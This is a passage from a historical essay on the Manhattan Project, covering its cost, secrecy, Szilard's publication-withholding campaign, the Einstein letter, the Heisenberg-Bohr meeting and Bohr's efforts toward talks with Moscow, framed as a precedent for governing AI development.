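# The Manhattan Project as a precedent for governing dual-use science: how atomic scientists dealt with politicians and rival states

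## The Manhattan Project, its scientists and the people they answered to

The Manhattan Project was the secret US-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. American aircraft dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki in August 1945. Many of the physicists, chemists and engineers who had worked on the bomb then spent years arguing, in public and in private, about what governments should do with it. They and those who later joined the argument are known as atomic scientists. They wrote to presidents, sat on advisory committees, lobbied Congress and met Soviet colleagues, with very mixed results. Researchers in artificial intelligence have taken an interest in that record because they too are building something that both their own governments and rival ones want.

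### Fission, and why the plants mattered

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter pieces and release a large amount of energy, a process called fission. Each fission also releases between two and three neutrons on average, which can split more nuclei. If every fission leads to at least one other, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction at a steady rate to produce heat, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart.

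Very few materials can sustain a chain reaction. The two most important are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), and both are hard to get. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it from uranium-238, and heavily shielded chemical plants then extract it from the used fuel.

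Making enriched uranium and plutonium took most of the money. The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Oak Ridge, the enrichment site in Tennessee, accounted for 60 percent of it, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, for another 20 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, accounted for 4 percent. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in a thousand Americans. Ord cautions against judging importance by spending, because no wartime government could have hired many more first-rate physicists at any price.

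Still, the budget explains why plans to control the bomb concentrated on mines and factories. Ideas were hard to control. Once news of fission was out, three physicists in different places saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Ore and enrichment plants are much harder to come by, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American study of 1946 that proposed an international agency for atomic energy, based its case on that scarcity. It argued that protection against misuse would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. But every route began with uranium. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, could add to the supply of explosive only after uranium had started the reaction. Rich deposits of either occur only under special geological conditions, so inspectors would have a limited number of places to watch. They would also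 have to watch the production plants, which the report ranks as perhaps the most dangerous operations because they produce the explosive material.

The argument was stronger in 1946 than it later became. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, but as Ord points out, low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolize for long. After the war, small American and Soviet teams also built working centrifuges, which enrich uranium about fifty times more efficiently than the wartime methods. But the Union of Concerned Scientists still describes a lack of fissile material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

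### From discovery to the Soviet test

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended less than eleven years after the discovery of fission. For most of the first four of those years, the US government spent very little on fission research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission |
| April 1939 | A team in Paris publishes measurements showing that fission frees enough neutrons for a chain reaction |
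| October 1939 | President Franklin Roosevelt receives a letter from Albert Einstein about uranium and sets up a small committee |
| 9 October 1941 | Vannevar Bush, his chief organiser of war research, briefs him on British findings that a bomb is feasible |
| June to September 1942 | The Army takes over the project; Leslie Groves takes command |
| August 1943 | Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, conclude the Quebec Agreement on atomic partnership |
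| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman succeeds him |
| 16 July 1945 | The project tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, in the test known as Trinity |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

### Who decided and who advised

Only a handful of people made policy. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* lists the members of the Top Policy Group, which was primarily responsible for broad decisions about uranium from late 1941: Bush, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague in the work. Bush and Conant, who represented science in the group, were both administrators by then. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942 in a one-sentence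 handwritten note that advised Bush to keep the papers in his own safe.

According to the historian Goldberg (1995) in *Big Science*, Bush wanted the Army in charge partly because he preferred not to ask Congress for funds, and the Corps of Engineers had a wartime budget large enough to hide the project in. The Corps' first choice of commander moved too slowly for Bush. In September 1942 it gave the job to Groves, an engineer officer who had been hoping for a combat command and who demanded promotion to brigadier general, saying that scientists would not otherwise respect him. He had first call on scarce materials, and Stimson and Roosevelt backed him whenever anyone questioned that priority. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

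Groves oversaw the laboratories. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, under the physicist Arthur Compton, worked on reactors and plutonium. Los Alamos, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapons. Oak Ridge was mainly an industrial site, though it had a pilot plutonium plant and its own scientists. The Chicago group was the first to write down postwar plans for atomic energy. It did so in July 1944, when, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, American planning for peacetime "began in earnest".

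Under the Quebec Agreement, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against a third party, or tell a third party about it, without the other's consent. Anyone who wanted to inform Moscow therefore had to persuade both the American president and Churchill, who wanted an Anglo-American monopoly.

Roosevelt and his advisers never settled on a shared plan for controlling the bomb after the war. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Roosevelt and Bush discussed postwar control "at some length" in October 1941, but nothing followed. *Present Status and Future Program* (Bush, 1942), a report to the other members of the policy group, recommended that the President give instructions on the subject "at the appropriate time". In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to keep the bomb utterly secret and to continue collaborating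 after the war. Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers. Bush and Conant, who suspected something of the kind, drafted their own plan for Stimson. It proposed free exchange of scientific information under an international organisation whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, plant or military facility in the world. The plan never reached Roosevelt, and Truman took office knowing nothing of the Hyde Park agreement.

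In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise Truman on using the bomb and on policy afterwards. Its Scientific Panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* says the panel was meant to connect the scientists with the policymakers. So the views of thousands of technical people had to reach the policymakers through four men, three of whom ran major parts of the project. Groves later said, in a passage the Nuclear Museum quotes, that the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public and other nations that the War Department had not decided alone.

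On at least one point, good advice reached top officials but did not decide policy. Bush and Conant thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years, and it took four. Groves had contended that it would take twenty. James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, wanted to press ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable, and the Interim Committee broadly followed his lead on keeping American superiority.

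### Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation, the rule that each person knows only what the job requires, predates Groves, but under him it spread to almost everything. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* sets out the two written rules: a person had to need classified information for the job, and could have only as much as the job demanded. Groves called this the heart of security and said that "each man should know everything he needed to know to do his job", and no more. Plant managers split up blueprints and orders so that no contractor could guess the purpose. Some workers at the electromagnetic enrichment plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making.

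Secrecy was also a way of managing the scientists. In a February 1942 letter, reproduced in the historian Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, Bush argued for bringing people who might be security risks into the project, where an oath and observation would keep them quiet. He thought that if a bomb came to look imminent, it might be best to bring in practically every physicist in the country who knew the subject. Less than two weeks later, Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy".

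Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia for its senior scientists, and in his written rules of June 1943 he sought a compromise between Groves's system and the open exchange that most of them wanted. Exchange between laboratories remained restricted. An agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos that same month named the individuals who could exchange information and excluded anything on production reactors, military weapons or the timing of various developments. A Chicago chemist who wanted to argue about how the government should use the bomb therefore had no authorised way of learning when it would be ready.

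Scientists complained mostly that the secrecy policy damaged their work. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, told Congress after the war that without its barriers "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy depressed him. Szilard's figure is one participant's guess, and others were more forgiving. James Franck, a senior figure at Chicago who disliked secrecy, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had needed to be unrelenting, though he thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

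The effect on policy is clearer than the effect on the physics. Groves also applied the rule to the executive branch and Congress. Wellerstein notes that the project's leaders had reason to fear Congress more than Germany, because Congress could cut the funds or force a public debate, while the Germans probably could not stop the bomb by learning of it. Stimson, Bush and Marshall briefed three House leaders in February 1944, and senior senators heard the same in June, because the next year's budget would need at least $600 million. These legislators then got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. When Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened in early 1945 to make public the rumours he had heard, Stimson persuaded him not to by promising him a visit. Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge that May.

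So the people who had thought hardest about the weapon could not discuss it outside their own sites, and most of the people with a constitutional say over it did not know it existed. Compartmentalisation does not explain everything, because Roosevelt did not tell Bush and Conant what he had signed even though they had clearance for the entire project.

### A vocabulary for control and contact

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. NTI's *Nuclear 101* applies the term to materials, equipment and expertise, and notes that some states have used civil programmes as cover for military ones. An enrichment plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs after some reconfiguring.

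The atomic scientists used "international control" to mean placing a dangerous technology under an international body with powers over national programmes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes taking the dangerous activities out of national hands altogether. This requires far more of a government than verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, using inspectors on the ground or instruments at a distance. The least demanding are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as advance notice of a test or a hotline between capitals, that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

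Track I is official diplomacy. Track II dialogue brings together unofficial people from rival states, often scientists or retired officials, to talk about policy. Diplomats call such talks Track 1.5 when serving officials also attend. A back channel is private contact between rival sides outside their normal diplomatic channels. Some Track II talks are also back channels, though a conference that publishes its proceedings would hardly count. Back channels also include contacts outside Track II, such as a president's personal envoy carrying a secret message.

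### Two uses of the precedent

People invoke the Manhattan Project in debates about AI for two different purposes. One is to argue for a crash programme run or funded by the state. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended first a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of others, a priority similar to the one Groves had. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

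The comparison has some merit as an example of speed, but it is less comfortable as an example of a race, because the American programme began out of fear of a German bomb, and Goldberg dates Germany's decision against an all-out effort to about the time the Americans committed to one. The steps the commission listed concern money, contracts and priority, and none deals with what the scientists inside such a programme could say about its aims, or to whom.

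The other use of the precedent starts from that omission and draws lessons for people who now build AI from how the atomic scientists behaved. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on nuclear precedents, some of which take this approach. Ord, whose study belongs to this literature, is cautious about how much such history can teach. He recommends reading it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

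The question to put to that history is when scientists' contact with politicians or adversaries changed policy. Seven efforts bear on it:

- Szilard's campaign of 1939 for secrecy and for Roosevelt's attention
- Niels Bohr's attempt to bring about talks with Moscow in 1944 and 1945
- the Chicago scientists' protest and their lobbying for civilian control
- the 1946 plan for international control
- the advice of 1949 against the hydrogen bomb
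- the Pugwash meetings between Western and Soviet scientists
- the test monitoring and laboratory exchanges of the 1980s and 1990s

The scientists' access to politicians is weak evidence that they influenced policy. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb and perhaps suggest later talks on making it "an aid to peace". At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not bring up talks. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the bomb, said he hoped it would be put to good use against Japan.

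## Szilard's secrecy campaign and the 1939 letter to Roosevelt

Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build one. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their more dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. According to the historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, they also suspected that he was after money because he took out patents. By December 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction too, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent a few weeks before he heard about fission.

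### The attempt to stop publication

The key question now was whether fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard, who was living in New York without a job, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. He first approached Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy and whose first response was "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about ten percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a ten percent chance of dying is not remote. Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

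On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was the other one most likely to do the experiment. He said that some physicists in New York were thinking of holding back results, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

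The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold them. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi wanted to publish at once. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the French would agree to withhold their results, because otherwise the Americans could read French work while keeping their own from the French.

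By the end of March Szilard and his friends had a fairly detailed plan. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators well, cabled it to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the editors would delay printing. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

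Joliot-Curie's group turned down Szilard's secrecy proposal. In their first reply, they called it "very reasonable" but too late, since the American press had already reported the Washington group's work in February. They had misunderstood the February story, which concerned delayed neutrons, a by-product too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard pointed this out the next day, and Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish anyway.

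The French had better reasons than the ones in the cable. Joliot-Curie believed in scientific openness. His team expected power stations long before bombs, and to raise money for them it needed to be first. They also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. As far as they could tell, the pact came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Fermi had written to them, but only to tell them that they had competition.

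On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, physicists sent separate letters to the education ministry and the War Office. Ord recounts that officials had held a secret meeting on fission by the end of the month, and that a War Office project followed immediately.

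Weart's judgment that the plan came "within an inch of success" may be generous. Only two groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so a pact between Paris and New York could have kept the neutron count secret for a while. But German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons on their own once they thought to look, so the pact would probably have delayed them by months rather than years.

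### Censorship without the government

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans did not. Szilard wanted the US government to organise secrecy, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral told the physicists that they could censor themselves however they liked.

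Szilard went on asking people one at a time to withhold their work. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis. That spring Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but gave in when George Pegram, the head of the physics department, made the same request. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce the element later named plutonium. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official secrecy system that did not exist, and Turner delayed publication.

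The system began a few weeks later. On 15 June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Protests arrived from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had known Szilard for years, had just joined a division of the National Research Council, and he used the position to propose that journal editors send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would circulate sensitive papers to a short list of people and publish them eventually, with the original date. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Within weeks American physicists had imposed complete censorship on fission research without government involvement.

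Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters. He also had an official-looking position, and he needed consent only from American editors and scientists, so no single foreign laboratory could block the plan.

Graphite is the best evidence that the secrecy campaign mattered. German physicists measured carbon's absorption later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that Fermi's unpublished figure could have corrected their mistake. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published correct findings on graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A result with Fermi's name on it would probably have been harder to miss. Keeping quiet about plutonium achieved less, because the Germans worked out that possibility themselves in July 1940.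 The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who saw that famous names had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, to check Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and reducing its risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. She credits him with several good predictions, but finds that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. She also finds that the campaign against publication probably slowed the German project "in expectation". The delay may have made little difference, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz judges Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best, which seems fair, though Breit's committee owed a good deal to his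 persistence.

### The letter and the money

The letter to Roosevelt grew out of a fear that Germany would buy uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner began to worry about this in July 1939, after Szilard's calculations suggested that a reactor of graphite and uranium was promising. Albert Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove out to Long Island to see him. He agreed to write, but to a Belgian minister instead of the queen. Szilard then consulted Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for the New Deal. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to take a letter directly to Roosevelt.

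Szilard wrote a long draft of the letter and a short one. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August. Sachs did not deliver it until October. By then the war was a month old, and the physicists were close to looking for someone else to deliver it.

Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which met on 21 October. The physicists meant to ask only for official approval, so that they could raise private money, but the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said about $2,000, for graphite. Adamson replied that a new weapon takes two wars to prove itself and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner answered that, if so, perhaps the Army's budget should be cut. The physicists were promised the $2,000 on the spot, and the sum later grew to $6,000.

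The money did not arrive until spring 1940. Szilard recalled that from the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States did a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. In March 1940 Szilard, who had begged other scientists not to publish, used the threat of publication to press the government. Einstein wrote to Sachs that Szilard's reactor paper would appear in print unless someone held it up. Sachs passed this on to Roosevelt, and the threat led to a second committee meeting. In June Briggs dissolved a group of technical advisers that included Szilard and Fermi. He feared that if the work failed, Congress would ask why he had spent money on advice from noncitizens.

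A British report did much more than the 1939 letter to bring about the American decision to build a bomb. In 1939, physicists who considered an atomic bomb thought it would need many tons of natural uranium. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would need only "a pound or two". Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which in July 1941 estimated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms and that a plant making ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times that, and the underestimate may well have made it easier to decide to go ahead.

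Briggs filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence about the results. They argued the case in Washington, and Bush briefed Roosevelt that October. Soviet intelligence had obtained a summary in September, about when the American scientists saw the work.

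Ord credits Szilard with starting the American political commitment and Oliphant and Lawrence with turning it into a major one. Grace gives the letter less credit, finding that the committee it produced does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord's spending figures support her, since the government spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The British findings were also made independently of Briggs and Einstein. The letter did lead to funding for the graphite in which Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption, which was real progress towards a reactor. But a serious programme came two years after Szilard reached the President, when someone could tell the government roughly how much uranium a bomb would take and what it would cost.

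### Heisenberg in Copenhagen

In September 1941, while Oliphant's news was circulating in Washington, Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium project, visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. The two had been close friends. According to The New York Review of Books, there is no dispute that Heisenberg told Bohr atomic bombs were possible and that Germany had a programme. People have argued ever since about his reasons for telling him.

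Heisenberg and Bohr left incompatible recollections of their meeting in Copenhagen, and American Repertory Theater's *What Really Happened in Copenhagen?* (2008) prints extracts from both. In a 1957 letter to the journalist Robert Jungk, Heisenberg wrote that he had asked Bohr whether physicists ought to work on uranium in wartime. He had told Bohr that a weapon would take a "terrific technical effort", which he hoped nobody could complete during the war. Heisenberg wrote that he had spoken only in allusions because he feared informers, and that Bohr had been too shocked to follow. In a reply he drafted but never sent, Bohr recalled a "firm impression" that Germany, under Heisenberg's leadership, was doing everything it could to build atomic weapons, and said that if he had looked shocked, this was why.

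Neither account is good evidence of what the men said. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* cautions that Bohr's papers are unfinished drafts written at least sixteen years after the meeting, and that he repeatedly got its date wrong. Heisenberg admitted that his memory might deceive him, and he had more reason than Bohr to improve the story. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German scientists interned by the British, including Heisenberg, reacted to Hiroshima by inventing a "self-serving story" that they had deliberately not built a bomb. Gottstein, a former colleague of Heisenberg's, is more sympathetic in *New insights?* (2002). He believes that Heisenberg wanted to ask Bohr whether the world's few nuclear physicists could agree not to build the weapon, but that Bohr ended the conversation before he could. Bohr's son Aage insisted that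 his father had never received any such plan.

Even on Gottstein's reading, the proposal had little chance. Heisenberg had to be vague to protect himself, which made him sound as if he were boasting or fishing for information. He also told the Danes to cooperate because Germany was going to win. He later conceded that an agreement by both sides not to build the bomb would, to exaggerate slightly, have favoured Hitler. Bohr came away believing that Germany was vigorously pursuing a bomb, just as it was losing interest in one. Heisenberg learned nothing about the Allied work. According to Physics World, Bohr did not know about that work himself until he escaped to Britain in 1943. The historian Holton concludes that the meeting "changed nothing in history except their old friendship".

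### Was there a race?

Some people who worry about AI cite the atomic bomb as an example of a mistaken race. The scientists joined the project to beat Germany to the bomb, but in 1942 German officials decided against a full programme because they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and needed the labour and materials elsewhere. On this view, the Manhattan Project deterred nobody and mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, because no peacetime government would have spent so much on them. A bomb that arrived after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been easier to control.

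The missile gap is a similar case. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough for a disarming first strike. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Ellsberg later wrote that his fear had been as unfounded as the earlier fear of a Nazi crash programme.

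The argument is sound as an account of German intentions after 1942, but much weaker as a criticism of what scientists did in 1939. Germany had a secret fission project by that spring, and nobody could have known about a decision its officials would not make for another three years. The letter to Roosevelt is also a poor choice for blame, because little followed from it. Oliphant's trip is a better choice for anyone who wants to blame the American bomb on a single act of persuasion.

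*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) shows that American fears of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. In June, Compton warned Bush from Chicago that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this, and assumed that German physicists were as good as his own. The warning also supported his request for a faster programme.

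Better information may have existed. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by that summer a Norwegian source had told the British where the captured Vemork plant was sending its heavy water. The water went to only two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, which suggested that the work was still experimental. The British apparently did not tell the Americans. Ord is puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the German project, given that fear of it was their main motive.

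Such a report probably would not have stopped the American project. Germany had shelved the bomb because its experts thought the job too big for anyone to finish during the war. The Americans had just concluded the opposite, so they had good reason to expect the Germans to change their minds. Much stronger evidence made no visible difference when it arrived. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress, and had told the Americans. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while "definite possibilities" remained against it. By Ord's figures, the project spent 51 percent of its entire budget in 1944.

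By June of that year Stimson was speaking to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. The Alsos mission was following the Allied armies through Europe to look for German atomic work. In November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Groves was not fully satisfied until the following spring, after his men had seized the German scientists and their materials.

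If convincing news that Germany was not close to a bomb had come early enough, it might have mattered more to the scientists than to Groves. Makhijani describes fear of a German bomb as the one overriding reason the leading physicists joined. Without it, some would presumably have stayed away in 1942. By late 1944 they had spent years on the problem and were close to solving it, and only one is known to have left because the German threat had gone.

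Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who later helped to found the Pugwash conferences. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves remark over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked but stayed until the end of the year, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Security officers then produced a dossier accusing him of spying for Moscow. He showed that much of it was invented, but according to *The New York Review of Books*, they still forbade him, on pain of arrest, to tell anyone why he was leaving. He told colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

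Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had stayed. Most often they said they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few admitted that leaving might have hurt their careers. He thought these scientists had a conscience about the bomb, but that the majority were content to let other people decide what to do with it.

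## Bohr's attempt to open talks with the Soviet Union, 1944-45

Niels Bohr came to the bomb project late. In early 1943 he turned down a secret British invitation to join the work because he still thought nobody could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. That September he fled Denmark for Sweden, as did thousands of other Danes of Jewish descent. When the British asked again, he accepted. Aaserud writes in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that a briefing in London convinced him at once that a bomb might be only months away. For the next year and a half, Bohr tried to get Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to Stalin about the weapon before they used it.

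Bohr had dealt with the Soviet authorities before. In 1934 they refused to let Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years, return to England after a summer visit home. Ernest Rutherford, the head of Kapitza's laboratory, wanted prominent European scientists to sign a joint appeal. Bohr thought this might give offence and advised a personal letter from someone the Russians respected. Four years later another Soviet physicist, Lev Landau, disappeared, and Bohr wrote directly to Stalin. He later raised the issue of the bomb in the same way, approaching powerful people privately and one at a time.

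### The argument

Bohr set out his case in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944 and a second dated 24 March 1945. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) quotes both at length. The writing is hard to follow, and Oppenheimer wrote in a 1964 essay for *The New York Review of Books* that it was easy "for even wise men not to know what Bohr was talking about".

Bohr's case for talks started from the claim that the Anglo-American monopoly would not last. Physicists everywhere had known the principles before the war. The project, though immense, had turned out much smaller than anyone might have expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive material. By March 1945 Bohr thought that any country with great industrial resources might soon be able to make atomic weapons. He had also told Roosevelt, in a letter of 7 September 1944, that once Germany fell,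 its experts and their experience would be equally available to all the victors. A Soviet physics journal printed the letter in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985).

Bohr expected other countries to start building bombs in secret. To prevent that, governments would have to open their industry and even their military preparations to one another. He thought this hardly conceivable unless every country got a guarantee of security in return. Control therefore required more trust than the Allies had, and Bohr's most original idea was that talks about control could create that trust. A government cannot find out whether a rival is sincere until it asks what the rival would give up. The danger was also new, so nobody had an entrenched position on it, and agreement on it might make older disputes easier to settle.

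Timing was crucial because in 1944 the Soviet Union was an ally and the bomb did not yet exist, so the Americans could raise the matter "in a spirit of friendly advice". Once they had a finished weapon, the same proposal would look like attempted coercion, and no great nation would give in to that.

The last step in Bohr's argument is the weakest. He wrote that "many reasons" justified the belief that Moscow would welcome the approach and cooperate loyally, but he named hardly any apart from the help that friendships between scientists might give. In March 1945 he went further and said that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once each government had considered what refusal would mean. He was less confident in private. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr knew openness would not be "quite in character" for the Soviet Union, and hoped that the offer itself might change Soviet policy.

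### Consultation, not blueprints

Bohr wrote that in the first conversations, governments need only ask what each would do if the possibilities of atomic physics, "which in outline are common knowledge", were to come true. He did not propose to give anyone a bomb design, and the Manhattan Project would carry on as before. Oppenheimer says that Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to raise the matter with Stalin, or with someone who had Stalin's authority.

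Full openness was to come later, as part of an agreement. Every country would then have complete access to scientific discoveries, and all major technical enterprises, including military ones, would be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date. The American plan of 1946 for an international atomic agency drew partly on these ideas. Under such a system, Soviet scientists would presumably have learned a good deal about making plutonium, but only in exchange for letting inspectors into their own plants.

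People have confused the two stages ever since. Ord, for instance, writes that Bohr wanted to share the weapon with the Soviets before it was used, but the published memoranda contain no such proposal.

### Frankfurter, Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr had no official standing in either government. Sir John Anderson, the chancellor of the exchequer, who oversaw the British side of the project, agreed with him. So did Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, but neither man thought it wise to back Bohr officially. They did approve of his talking to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to Roosevelt whom Bohr already knew. Frankfurter had heard about the project in general terms but had no clearance for it.

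Early in 1944 Frankfurter took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt. He then told Bohr that the President was impressed and wanted to discuss the subject with Churchill. In April Bohr travelled to London to deliver this message, which he had heard only from Frankfurter.

Bohr also had a letter waiting at the Soviet embassy in London from Kapitza, who was now running his own research in Moscow. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape and invited him to come and work among friends there. Bohr and the British secret service both suspected a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. They wrote the reply together, thanking Kapitza warmly and saying that Bohr had other plans for promoting scientific cooperation after the war. Bohr handled the letter correctly, but the invitation could still make his calls for talks with the Russians look suspect.

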